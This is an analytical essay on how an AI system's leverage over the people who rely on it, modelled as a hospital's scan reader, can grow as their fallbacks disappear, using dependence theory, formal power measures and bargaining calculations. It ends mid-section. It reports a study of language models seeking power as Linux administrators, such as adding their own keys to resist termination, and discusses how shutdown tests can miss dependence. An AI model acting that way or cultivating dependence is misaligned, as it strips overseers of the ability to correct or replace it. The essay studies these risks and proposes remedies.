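# How an AI's leverage over humans can rise while its own options stay the same

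## Power as one's own options and power as another's dependence

A party's bargaining leverage is the most that another party would concede to keep its cooperation. A party can have leverage for years without making a demand. The term is usually applied to firms, or to workers and employers, but an artificial intelligence (AI) system can also have leverage over the people who rely on it. It can gain leverage by becoming able to do more, but also without any change in its abilities, if those people lose their alternatives to it.

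Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read its scans, and the only other company that sells a comparable system closes. The AI's accuracy and speed stay the same, but the hospital is in a weaker position to refuse it anything. Before the closure, if the AI's supplier had asked for a higher fee or for access to patient records, the hospital could have refused and moved its scans to the rival. It can still use its own staff or a regional centre that reads scans, but both are worse than the rival's system, so the hospital would now put up with more before it stopped using the AI.

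Whether the AI has become more powerful depends on what one means by power. Power can mean what an agent is able to do or how much others need it. In the hospital example, the AI has gained power only in the second sense.

### Power as ability

Formal work on power in AI mostly treats it as an ability. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their examples, money brings power because it helps with so many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because most goals are harder to pursue. This definition is attractive for AI safety because one can apply it without knowing what the agent wants. If a position is useful for most goals, an agent with unknown goals will probably have a reason to seek it.

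*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives a more general version, in which an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. On the simplest precise definition of "wider", one position gives at least as much power as another if the agent can bring about every distribution from it that it could from the other. A destroyed agent has only one distribution left, the one that results without it. A surviving agent could (with some idealisation) get that same distribution by doing nothing, and usually has others. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the position with the strictly larger set. He also proves that many pairs of positions can't be ranked, which limits what the theory can predict. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*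 (2022) also emphasises options, suggesting that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name for power-seeking.

The scan reader can read a scan or stay idle, just as it could before the rival closed. If the only outcomes counted are the AI working and the AI idle, its option set hasn't changed. If the outcomes include whether a patient's scan gets read, the answer is less clear, because staying idle now has a worse consequence than before. Empowerment, attainable utility and reachability, three formal measures from the ability view, all depend on which outcomes are counted.

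### Power as dependence

Philosophers describe this contrast as one between "power to" and "power over". In Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024), "power to" is close to plain ability, while "power over" is a relation in which one party can at least get another to do what it otherwise would not do. The hospital's trouble after the rival closes is a matter of "power over".

The classic theory of where such power comes from is sociological. Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power belongs to the relation between people or groups. He objected to treating it as an attribute of one person or group, as researchers do when they ask who the powerful people in a town are and then rank them. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so he argued that saying someone has power is empty unless one also says over whom.

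His theory starts from dependence. Actor A, a person or a group, depends on actor B when B can help or hinder A in getting something. That dependence grows with A's stake in the goals that B's cooperation serves, which Emerson calls "motivational investment", and it shrinks as those goals become available to A outside the relation. The cost of an alternative counts as well: a second supplier whose system would take a year to install is only partly available. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Emerson then equates the two quantities, once in each direction:

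$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}, \qquad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

Here $P_{ab}$ is the power of A, the AI, over B, the hospital, and $D_{ba}$ is B's dependence on A. When the rival closes, the hospital's stake stays the same, since the same patients need the same scans. But the hospital has fewer alternatives, so it depends more on the AI. By the equation, the AI's power over the hospital therefore rises without any change in the AI.

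One of Emerson's illustrations shows the same change in reverse. Two children have only each other to play with until a third moves in nearby and befriends one of them. The child without the new friend is the same playmate as before, but now has less power over the other, who can play elsewhere. If the newcomer moves away, that power returns. The newcomer's departure corresponds to the loss of the rival scan reader.

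Emerson insists that power in this sense need not be visible in every encounter, because it appears only when the stronger party demands something the weaker party would rather not give. He also allows that dependence in one domain can lead to concessions in another, so a hospital that needs its scans read may end up conceding something about patient records. Leverage, defined as the most a party would concede, is close to what Emerson describes as the resistance that could be overcome. His theory gives no unit of measurement, since he specifies only the direction in which stake and alternatives each affect power and treats how they combine as an empirical question. The theory can show that the AI gains leverage, but measuring how much requires payoffs for both sides and some account of how they bargain.

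A relation is unbalanced when one side depends more on the other. Emerson derives four operations that would bring it back towards balance, two for each side's dependence. For the hospital they would look something like this:

- The hospital reduces its stake in what the AI provides, for instance by ordering fewer scans. Emerson calls this withdrawal.
- The hospital cultivates alternatives. It signs a contract with a second supplier, or keeps its own staff in practice.
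- The AI's side acquires a larger stake in what the hospital provides. Emerson has in mind the giving of status, which costs the giver little: a supplier that values being known as this hospital's choice has something to lose.
- The AI's side loses its own alternatives. This is what coalitions achieve, as when hospitals negotiate as a single customer and leave the supplier nobody else to sell to.

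The hospital can lose its fallbacks if the rival supplier leaves, its staff's skills fade, or the regional centre closes. Each of these is the reverse of cultivating alternatives. The hospital's stake and the AI side's dependence on the hospital stay the same. Only the availability of alternatives changes, which further weakens the hospital, already the weaker party.

Emerson held that unbalanced relations are unstable and tend to correct themselves, but the mechanism he describes begins with the use of power. The stronger party makes demands, and the burden of meeting them triggers the balancing operations. If the supplier asks for nothing, the hospital has little to complain about and little reason to pay for a second contract, so its alternatives can keep shrinking. This inference from Emerson's mechanism suggests that leverage may build up most easily where nobody is exercising it. Even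 when demands do come, the weaker party may respond with what Emerson calls cost reduction, a change in its own values that makes giving in less painful. A hospital that persuades itself that sharing patient records is harmless finds that demand easier to meet but remains just as exposed to later ones.

### What happens to other people in a model of one agent

Calculating what an agent can do requires a formal model of the world it acts in. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, which *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines. The process has five parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as "a scan is waiting". An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as reading the scan or staying idle. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, for each state and action. The reward function assigns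 a number to each state and action, and represents the agent's goal. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that selects an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent's task is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total of discounted reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

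Here $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ the reward at the next, and so on. The state $s$ and action $a$ at each step determine its reward, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen under policy $\pi$. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \cdots = 5$.

There is only one agent in this picture, and the hospital has to go somewhere. It goes into the transition probabilities. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a "solipsistic view", in which other agents can only be part of the environment and are therefore fixed in their behaviour. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes how the step works: given the policies of all the other agents, one draws their actions from those policies and feeds them, along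 with the remaining agent's action, into the rules of the shared world. Suppose the hospital is the only other party and its policy depends only on the current state. Then the AI's transition probabilities are

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_H(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $b$ runs over the hospital's possible actions, $\pi_H$ is the hospital's policy, and $T$ gives the chance of the next state $s'$ when both parties have acted. Say the AI stays idle while a scan waits. The hospital sends the scan to the rival, and the rival usually reads it correctly. In the AI's decision process all of that shrinks to one number, the chance that an idle AI is followed by a properly read scan. When the rival closes, the hospital sends the scan to a worse fallback and the number falls. And if the states record only whether the AI is working or idle, there is no such number to fall.

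Unlike Emerson's theory, this model leaves out the hospital's stake. It may still include the hospital's alternatives, as an entry in a table of probabilities, but its only reward function is the AI's. Because the model doesn't represent what the hospital stands to lose, it can't represent how much the hospital would concede.

This simplification works well for many purposes, provided that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) includes a proposition that fixed behaviour by the other players turns a game into a one-agent decision process. When their policies change from one round to the next, the rules of the agent's problem change too, and a standard guarantee that learning will settle on the right answer no longer applies. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise explains that the transition probabilities each agent faces depend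 on the other agents' policies, so they can change even when the underlying world does not. A Markov game avoids the problem by giving every party its own actions and reward function. But then no single best policy exists, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* notes, because each party's best response depends on what the others do.

### What a test for power-seeking counts

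The two ideas of power also lead to different safety checks for deployed systems. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, as administrators of a Linux computer in an isolated environment. They define power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. For each task, they set a baseline of the minimum access and resources needed and looked for actions that exceeded it. For instance, a model that was asked to set up secure remote login and also added its own key to the main administrator account would count as seeking self-preservation. The other categories of power-seeking are increased autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment.

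The models worked under four conditions, with and without a threat of termination for passing fewer than 70% of the tests, and with and without a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Another language model, acting as judge, flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to 5.56% across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but Azarm and colleagues think some of its flagged behaviour was closer to hallucination than to strategy, such as when it began the next job in the queue without instructions. The correction also assumes that the judge was right about all 2,749 tasks it cleared. The reviewers read only a sample of these and agreed with the judge on every one they read.

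All five categories are things that a system does. Suppose a company runs one of these models as its administrator and, over a couple of years, lets go of every employee who could do the work by hand. The model types the same commands as before, takes no extra privileges and hides nothing, so a test of this kind would give it the same score at the end as at the beginning, even though switching it off would now leave the company with nobody to do the work. *SysAdmin* sets out to measure a propensity and does so, but a low score is weak evidence about leverage, and it would be a mistake to read it as general reassurance about control.

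*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a situation that such a score would miss. An organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention harder and harder because it has no workable alternative and is under strong pressure to keep the system running. Tests that count resistance to shutdown can miss this too, because a system shows resistance only if somebody tries to shut it down, and an organisation without a fallback may never try. The same work lists the remedies one would expect from Emerson: independent fallback systems, people who retain the relevant expertise, and tested transition procedures.

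### Memory that users cannot take elsewhere

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to AI assistants that keep a long record of their dealings with each user. The valuable resource is access to the shared past, such as what the user decided, what worked, and what the user promised. Users leave the remembering to the assistant because it does it reliably. After a while, they can no longer manage the relationship without the assistant's memory, although the assistant can function without theirs. Dorri and Zwick argue that this dependence deepens when users cannot take the record to another provider, because switching then means starting again from nothing. It deepens further when one assistant covers many areas of life, and when users come to believe that they could not cope alone.

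Portability is what Emerson calls availability, and the spread over many areas of life raises the user's stake. The argument is conceptual, with propositions for others to test but no measurements. The case is also less clean than the hospital, because an assistant that accumulates years of records becomes able to do more, so its ability and the user's dependence grow together. Holding the archive fixed separates the two. If a provider withdraws the tool for exporting users' history, the assistant has the same records as the day before, but leaving it is harder. Dorri and Zwick favour, among other remedies, rights to carry one's data to another provider, which would reduce dependence by restoring an alternative.

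### Who holds the leverage

Dorri and Zwick locate the advantage with the AI "and the organization behind it". The organization matters because a scan reader that cannot decline to read scans has no way to bargain, while its supplier can threaten to end the contract. According to Lazar, if the people who design or deploy a system have effective control of it, they hold the power. If the system can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control, the power is very likely its own. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, draws a similar line in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party in the bargaining is the people who control it.

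Mohseni takes from biology a description of leverage as the ability to withhold something that a partner needs. A company can hold that ability as easily as a machine can. Who holds it greatly affects what they are likely to demand, but not the most that the hospital would concede, provided that the hospital would lose the same service in either case by refusing. The hospital has to weigh the terms against its best remaining fallback, whether they come from a sales department or from the system itself. "The AI's leverage" can therefore be shorthand for the leverage of whoever can stop the reading.

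## The example: a hospital, an AI scan reader and three fallbacks

Suppose the hospital has 100 scans to read each week. The AI either reads them or stays idle, and when it works it reads all 100 correctly and on time. When it stays idle, the hospital turns to a fallback. It has three at the start:

- The rival supplier's system would read 90 of the 100 correctly and on time.
- The hospital's own staff would read 60.
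- A regional reading centre, which serves several hospitals, would read 40.

The hospital sends every scan to the best fallback it still has. The fallback value, $p$, is the share of scans that this fallback reads correctly and on time, so $p$ starts at 0.9. All the hospital's figures and the results that follow from them are hypothetical.

At stage 0 all three fallbacks are intact. At stage 1 the rival leaves the market, the staff become the best fallback, and $p$ falls to 0.6. At stage 2 the hospital has stopped training its staff to read scans. Their score drops from 60 to 20, which puts them behind the regional centre, and $p$ falls to 0.4. At stage 3 the centre closes. Only the out-of-practice staff remain, and $p$ is 0.2. The AI can still read 100 scans a week, as it could at the start. In symbols,

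$$p = \max(0.9\,r,\; k,\; 0.4\,c)$$

where $r$ is 1 while the rival is in business and 0 afterwards, $c$ is 1 while the centre is open and 0 afterwards, and $k$ is 0.6 for trained staff and 0.2 for untrained staff.

Limiting the hospital to one fallback at a time is a simplification. If the staff and the centre fall short only because they lack time, the hospital could split the scans between them. The staff would read 60 and the centre the other 40, so the rival's exit would not reduce the total. The loss of skills would then cut the total to 60, and the closure of the centre would cut it to 20. The final total is the same as with one fallback at a time, but the reductions come from different losses. The model also lets the hospital switch instantly, which favours the hospital.

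Suppose the staff also read 60 scans a week before the hospital used any AI. From stage 2 onwards, the hospital can't get back to that position by refusing the AI's terms, because its best fallback would read only 40 scans, and later only 20. In a model of humanity bargaining with AI, Mohseni distinguishes the no-interaction baseline, which is what a party would have without the other, from the disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, so a deal acceptable to both can still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never interacted. In the model, the human disagreement point falls below the baseline because people lose something when bargaining fails, whether by fighting or by losing land, energy and materials to the AI in competition. The hospital's fallback drops below its baseline without any conflict.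 Mohseni also assumes that humans lose leverage as AI becomes more capable, whereas the scan reader is no more capable at stage 3 than at stage 0.

### How one fallback hides the loss of another

The three losses need not come in that order. There are eight possible combinations:

| Losses | Rival reads | Own staff read | Centre reads | Best fallback | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stage 0) | 90 | 60 | 40 | Rival | 0.9 |
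| Rival (stage 1) | – | 60 | 40 | Own staff | 0.6 |
| Staff skills | 90 | 20 | 40 | Rival | 0.9 |
| Centre | 90 | 60 | – | Rival | 0.9 |
| Rival and staff skills (stage 2) | – | 20 | 40 | Centre | 0.4 |
| Rival and centre | – | 60 | – | Own staff | 0.6 |
| Staff skills and centre | 90 | 20 | – | Rival | 0.9 |
| All three (stage 3) | – | 20 | – | Own staff | 0.2 |

While the rival is in business, $p$ stays at 0.9 even if the hospital stops training its staff and the regional centre closes. A manager who asked how the hospital would cope without the AI next week would get the same answer as before. If the rival then left, $p$ would fall from 0.9 to 0.2 in one step.

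This makes it hard to say how much any one loss reduces the hospital's cover. Ending the training doesn't reduce it while the rival remains. Once the rival has gone, ending the training reduces cover by 20 scans a week if the centre is open and 40 if the centre has closed. The rival's exit reduces it by 30, 50 or 70, depending on which other fallbacks have already gone. Whoever ends the training while the rival is in business can correctly report that the saving has not weakened the hospital's cover. The people who close the regional centre can say the same, and neither group needs to know about the other's decision.

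Engineers know this problem from machines with backup parts. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) calls an element redundant if it has backups to do its work when it fails. Some backups sit idle until they are needed, and can fail without anyone noticing. Downer's example is the rudder control of the Boeing 737, in which one sliding part did most of the work and a second lay in reserve. The US aviation regulator objected in 1995 that the reserve part could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. *How Complex Systems Fail* makes the more general point that people regard hidden flaws as minor because no single one is enough to cause a failure.

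*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that what matters is whether people can still reverse a delegation in practice. $p$ roughly measures this, but the table shows that it can stay high while the hospital's position gets worse. It would help to track the value of the second-best fallback as well. With the rival still in business, that value falls from 60 to 40 when the staff lose their skills, and to 20 once the centre has also closed.

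A hospital with three fallbacks may also think it is unlikely to lose all of them. Engineers often estimate the reliability of a system with backups by multiplying the failure probabilities of its parts. In Downer's illustration, two parts that each fail with probability 0.0001 will both fail with probability 0.00000001. By the same reasoning, if each of the hospital's fallbacks had a 10% chance of disappearing in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year would be 1 in 1,000.

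The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason. The hospital's fallbacks are much less alike, but they may still have a common cause of failure. If cheap AI reading spreads through a region, rival suppliers could lose customers, hospitals could see less reason to train staff, and the regional centre could run short of work.

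### What it means for the AI's options to stay the same

The AI's option set is the set of outcomes it can bring about by its own actions, under a stated description of the world. To say exactly when the losses leave it unchanged, one has to split the hospital's situation into two parts. Let $x$ be the AI's own activity, working or idle. Let $f$ be the state of the fallbacks: whether the rival is in business, whether the staff are trained and whether the centre is open. If $a$ is the AI's action this week, and $x'$ and $f'$ are next week's activity and fallbacks, the option set stays fixed when

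$$P(x', f' \mid x, f, a) = P(x' \mid x, a)\; P(f' \mid f)$$

The left side is the chance of a particular activity and a particular set of fallbacks next week, given everything about this week. The condition is that this chance is the product of two factors. The activity factor, $P(x' \mid x, a)$, doesn't depend on the fallbacks. The fallback factor, $P(f' \mid f)$, doesn't depend on the AI's activity or its action.

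Say the rival has a 5% chance of closing in any week. If the AI reads scans this week, it will be working next week, and if it stays idle, it will be idle next week. The chance that the rival will have closed by then is 5% either way, and the closure doesn't change what reading or idling leads to. The condition requires the three fallbacks to be independent of the AI but allows them to depend on one another, as they would if they had a common cause of failure.

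Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn from rewards, use the same condition to help agents learn faster by ignoring what they can't affect. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) calls the part of the world that an agent's actions may affect endogenous and the rest exogenous. It also requires the reward to depend only on the endogenous part. Its example is a person walking a forest trail while birds fly overhead in a pattern of their own, which is irrelevant to any decision the person makes. The fallbacks are similarly irrelevant to the scan reader's decisions, though the hospital has good reason to watch them.

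Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, ask for less. In their definition the exogenous part must develop on its own, but it may influence what happens to the part that the agent controls. In the hospital's symbols:

$$P(x', f' \mid x, f, a) = P(x' \mid x, f, a)\; P(f' \mid f)$$

Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) also use this looser version in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) rules out any interaction between the two parts, and notes that this is stricter than the definition Dietterich and colleagues introduced.

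The hospital example needs the strict version of the condition. Suppose that when the regional centre closes, a regulator forbids the supplier to switch the reader off. The looser condition still holds, because the AI had no influence over the closure. But the AI can no longer bring about an idle week by choosing to stay idle, so the hospital's loss of a fallback has also removed one of the AI's options.

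Turner and colleagues offer a way to list the options themselves. For each policy, they add up the agent's expected visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.8, an AI that is working now and always reads has a total of 5 for working and 0 for idle. If it stops for good, the totals are 1 and 4, and if it alternates, they are about 2.8 and 2.2. These are the only pairs possible under rules that pick one fixed action for each activity. The list is the same at every stage because it depends only on the activity factor.

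The AI's behaviour may still change, because its supplier might keep it working while the rival is in business and withhold it once the rival has gone. Efroni and colleagues warn that the exogenous and endogenous parts of the world become entangled when a policy depends on the exogenous part. Logs of the AI's activity would therefore vary with the state of the fallbacks, but that would not show that the AI had gained an option. It could have stayed idle at any stage, but its supplier had no reason to make it do so until the rival had gone.

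### The argument

With the condition in place, the argument that leverage and measured power can come apart is short:

1. The measure of the AI's power depends only on the activity factor.
2. The losses are changes in the fallbacks, and they leave the activity factor as it was.
3. The AI's leverage depends on the fallbacks, because the hospital will concede more to keep the AI when its best fallback is worse.
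4. So the AI's leverage can rise while the measure of its power stays the same.

Losing a fallback can increase the AI's leverage over the hospital, but it doesn't always. If the regional centre closes while the rival is still in business, $p$ stays the same, and so does the hospital's reason to concede.

The premise about the measure doesn't follow from the factoring condition, since one can choose a measure that also counts the fallbacks. Suppose the AI's reward is the sum of two parts, one for its own activity and one for every week in which it has no rival. Dietterich and colleagues prove that when a reward splits in this way, the expected total splits too, and the agent can find its best policy while ignoring the part it can't affect. The AI would therefore behave identically with or without the rival, but its expected total reward would rise when the rival left. A measure based on that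 total would reflect the rival's departure even though the AI's options were the same.

In the example, the losses don't change the activity factor, because the AI's accuracy, speed and freedom to stay idle don't depend on who else reads scans. They might change it at a hospital whose supplier used the centre's scans to improve its system, since the centre's closure could make that system worse.

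The premise about leverage comes from the theory of dependence. Emerson argued that how one relation works depends on the whole network of relations around it, even when the other parties aren't involved in it. Here, the rival takes no part in the dealings between the hospital and the AI's supplier, but its presence limits what the supplier could get from the hospital.

Turner and colleagues leave open whether, and under what conditions, an agent that seeks power takes power away from others. Their question does not cover this example, in which the hospital loses bargaining strength to an AI that has not sought power.

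### Where the premises fail

The premise about the measure fails if the description of the world includes what happens to people. So far a state has recorded only whether the AI is working or idle, which is the own-activity description. An outcome description records only whether anyone read the scan, and a full description also records who read it. When the description includes the outcome, staying idle leads to a properly read scan with probability $p$, which falls from 0.9 at stage 0 to 0.2 at stage 3, so a measure calculated from $p$ may change too. Mathematics can't settle which description to use. An engineer who wants to know whether a system has acquired new abilities might reasonably choose the own-activity description, while one who is worried about patients would want a description that includes what happens to them.

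The factoring also fails if people respond to what the AI does. The model has two actions, reading and staying idle, and a demand for patient records would be a third. A hospital that received such a demand might start training its staff again or look for another supplier. Even an unexplained idle week could have that effect. Next week's fallbacks would then depend on the AI's action, so the AI's side would have some influence over them, though mostly to its own disadvantage.

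A less visible failure occurs if the AI's own service causes the loss of skills. In the example, the staff lose their skills because the hospital stops training them, which it would have done whether or not the AI worked that week. In a real hospital, the staff might lose them because the AI leaves them nothing to practise on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a feedback loop in which people lose ability, depend more on AI assistance, and then lose their skills faster. The fallback factor would then have to become $P(f' \mid f, x, a)$, which gives the AI some control over the fallbacks and so changes the calculation of its empowerment.

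The method that Dietterich and colleagues use to find exogenous variables suggests a test. The condition fails if knowing whether the AI read the scans this week helps predict the staff's skill next week, once their present skill is taken into account. In practice, Dietterich and colleagues accept any dependence below a small threshold, and Efroni and colleagues point out that certifying a variable as exogenous can take an infeasible amount of data when the agent's effect on it is small. Small effects can still matter over a long period. If the AI's work had a 0.5% chance each week of causing the staff to lose their skills, the effect would be easy to miss, but the chance of losing them within five years would be about 73%.

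Maran and colleagues acknowledge a similar approximation. They assume that a reservoir's net inflow doesn't depend on how much water the operator releases. Releases do affect it, because evaporation varies with the water's surface area, so they limit the assumption to reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. They also treat share prices as independent of a retail investor's decisions, which would be harder to defend for a very large fund.

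Whether the AI contributed to the rival's exit also depends on scale. The rival's survival hardly depends on whether the AI reads scans at one hospital among hundreds. But if the same system reads scans for most of those hospitals, its success may be the reason the rival closed.

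## How much leverage the AI gains as the fallbacks go

Emerson's theory predicts that the AI's leverage rises as the hospital loses its fallbacks, but not by how much. Suppose each scan read correctly and on time is worth one point to the hospital. A week of the AI's work is then worth 100 points, which the hospital and the AI's side (whoever can stop the reading) have to divide. The AI's side might take its share as a fee, access to records, or any other concession from the hospital.

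If they fail to agree, the AI stays idle and each side gets its disagreement payoff. The hospital's payoff is the value of its best fallback, $d = 100p$, which is 90, 60, 40 and 20 points at stages 0 to 3. The AI side's payoff is 0 at every stage.

The calculations treat the fallbacks as free. If the rival charged 15 points for its 90 scans, the hospital's fallback at stage 0 would be worth only 75. But a rival that wanted the contract would have reason to cut its price, and they assume it would cut it to zero.

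### The ceiling on concessions

Let $x$ be the number of points that go to the AI's side. The hospital keeps $100 - x$, and it prefers a deal to its fallback as long as $100 - x$ is more than $d$. The most it would concede is therefore

$$x_{\max} = 100 - d$$

This is the AI's leverage as defined at the outset, and it comes to 10, 40, 60 and 80 points at the four stages. It grows eightfold while the AI reads the same 100 scans. Each scan lost from the best fallback adds one point, so the rival's exit adds 30 and each later loss adds 20.

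The AI's side could get almost all of this if it could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. At stage 3, the hospital would still do better by accepting an offer that left it with 21 points than by taking its fallback of 20. If the hospital can make offers too, it may get more than that, but predicting when and how much more requires a theory of bargaining.

### Splitting the gain equally

The best-known theory is the mathematician John Nash's. As Mohseni summarises it, the agreement maximises the product of what each party gains over its disagreement payoff. The hospital's gain is $100 - x - d$ and the AI side's is $x$, so the quantity to maximise is

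$$x\,(100 - d - x)$$

The two gains always add up to $100 - d$. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each side gains half:

$$x = \frac{100 - d}{2}$$

The AI's side gets 5, 20, 30 and 40 points. At stage 0, for example, a deal creates only 10 points more than the rival would provide. Each side takes 5 of them, and the hospital ends up with 95.

An equal split assumes that the two sides are equally good at bargaining. A more general version gives the AI's side a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and its share becomes $w(100 - d)$. Mohseni uses this kind of weight to represent advantages such as patience, commitment and speed of action. With a weight of 0.8 the AI's side would get 8, 32, 48 and 64 points, and as the weight approaches 1 its share approaches the ceiling. For any fixed weight above zero, the share at stage 3 is eight times the share at stage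 0. Mohseni also checks his own results against two other solutions, one that equalises the two sides' absolute gains and one that equalises each side's gain as a fraction of the largest gain it could have had. In the hospital example both give the same division as Nash's, because points transfer one for one between the sides and the largest possible gain is $100 - d$ for each.

### When the threat to leave is empty

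Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, objected to the habit of treating every alternative as a disagreement payoff. An alternative that a bargainer can get only by breaking off the talks is an outside option. On their analysis, it affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it.

The reasoning is easiest to see if the hospital can't use its fallback while the talks continue. Suppose the scans pile up unread, and neither side gets anything until they agree or the hospital leaves for good. The two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay destroys 1% of the value.

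Leave the fallback out for a moment, and let $v$ be what the side making an offer can keep. The other side could refuse and make its own offer in the next round, which is worth $0.99v$ to it now. So the side making the offer has to give up $0.99v$ and keeps the rest:

$$v = 100 - 0.99v, \qquad v \approx 50.25$$

The split is almost exactly even, and it gets closer to even as the delay between offers gets cheaper.

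Now put the fallback back in. A hospital that dislikes an offer can stay and make a counter-offer, which is worth about 50 points, or leave and take $d$. It will choose whichever is better, and the AI's side needs to match only that one. Ignoring the small advantage of making the first offer, the AI's side gets

$$x = \min(50,\; 100 - d)$$

This gives 10, 40, 50 and 50 points.

The loss of staff skills lowers the hospital's fallback from 60 to 40, but the hospital's share falls only from 60 to 50, because it can get about 50 by continuing to bargain. The closure of the regional centre then lowers the fallback to 20. This adds nothing to the AI's leverage here, because the hospital would not have left even with a fallback of 40 and had already stopped relying on the centre as a threat.

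| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's fallback | 90 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| AI's leverage (ceiling on concessions) | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| AI's share, equal split of the gain | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| AI's share, outside-option principle | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The AI's side does better under the outside-option principle than under the equal split even at stage 0, when the hospital has an excellent fallback, because a good outside option protects the hospital only up to its own value. The AI's side has to match the 90 points that the rival would provide, but it doesn't have to share the remaining 10.

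Before the hospital used any AI, it got 60 points from its staff. Under the outside-option principle, its total is 50 from stage 2 onwards, so it is worse off than before. Under the equal split, its total at stage 3 is 60, the same as it started with.

### Which calculation fits which negotiation

If a supplier sells to hundreds of hospitals on standard terms without negotiating, the ceiling is the best guide to its leverage. Each hospital can only accept or refuse the terms, so a supplier that knows a hospital's fallback can offer terms only slightly better than that fallback.

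The equal split suits a dispute in which the hospital uses its fallback while the talks go on. Each week without a deal, the hospital gets $d$ and the AI's side gets nothing, so the two sides bargain only over the extra $100 - d$. The example fits this case because the hospital can switch instantly and from week to week. The outside-option principle suits a fallback that the hospital can use only by ending the relationship, such as a rival that insists on a five-year contract.

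Some fallbacks may be available during a dispute while others are not. Suppose the rival insists on a long contract, but the staff and the regional centre can fill in at short notice. At stage 0 the staff would cover 60 scans during a dispute, and getting half of the remaining 40 would bring the hospital to 80. The rival offers 90, so the AI's side has to match that and gets 10. The AI's side gets 20 after the rival leaves, then 30 and 40 after the next two losses, so each loss adds 10 points, including the last. Whether closing the regional centre strengthens the AI's side therefore depends on whether the centre could have started reading scans at short notice.

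### Suppliers that can be left out

Sociologists have studied the same question with laboratory networks, in which participants divide resources but can deal only with certain others. *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure* (Emanuelson, 2020) works through the simplest network, a pair. The two agree at the point where their resistance is equal, and each gets 18 dollars. An advantage arises only in a wider network, for example when one party can be excluded from trading.

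If an AI supplier that reads scans and a hospital could deal only with each other, they would divide the 100 points evenly under both the equal split and the outside-option principle. Suppose the hospital gains a second, equally good supplier but can deal with only one of them each week. Because the other gets no work that week, each supplier has reason to undercut its rival until neither has anything left to give up. The first supplier's share falls from 50 to about 0, although it still has one possible customer and reads scans as well as before. If the second supplier then closes, the first supplier's share returns to 50.

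This prediction assumes that people who are left out of an exchange offer more next time and people who are included ask for more. *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks* (1997) tested both parts of this assumption in a new experimental setting. The tendency to concede after being excluded was significantly greater than the tendency to raise demands after a successful exchange. The participants were people in a laboratory, not firms, but if suppliers behave similarly, most of what the AI's side gains from a rival's exit would come from no longer having to make concessions. The hospital might then see its discounts stop without seeing any increase in demands.

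The value of a given position in a network is less settled. *Exclusion and Power* (Skvoretz and Willer, 2010) tested four competing theories of it.

In the hospital example, the AI's side can keep up to 10 points because the rival is slightly worse than the AI. The rival can cut its price to zero and leave the hospital with 90 points, so the AI's side has to leave it at least that much. The 10 points match the outside-option figure for stage 0 and are double the equal split. Mohseni proves a similar result for the opposite case, in which several human groups can supply something that an AI needs. If the groups are identical, each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on what they supply. He also notes that AIs that are copies of one model, or that one developer runs, may bargain as a single party. A second supplier that licenses the same scan reader might therefore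 be no fallback.

### How people respond to a fallback

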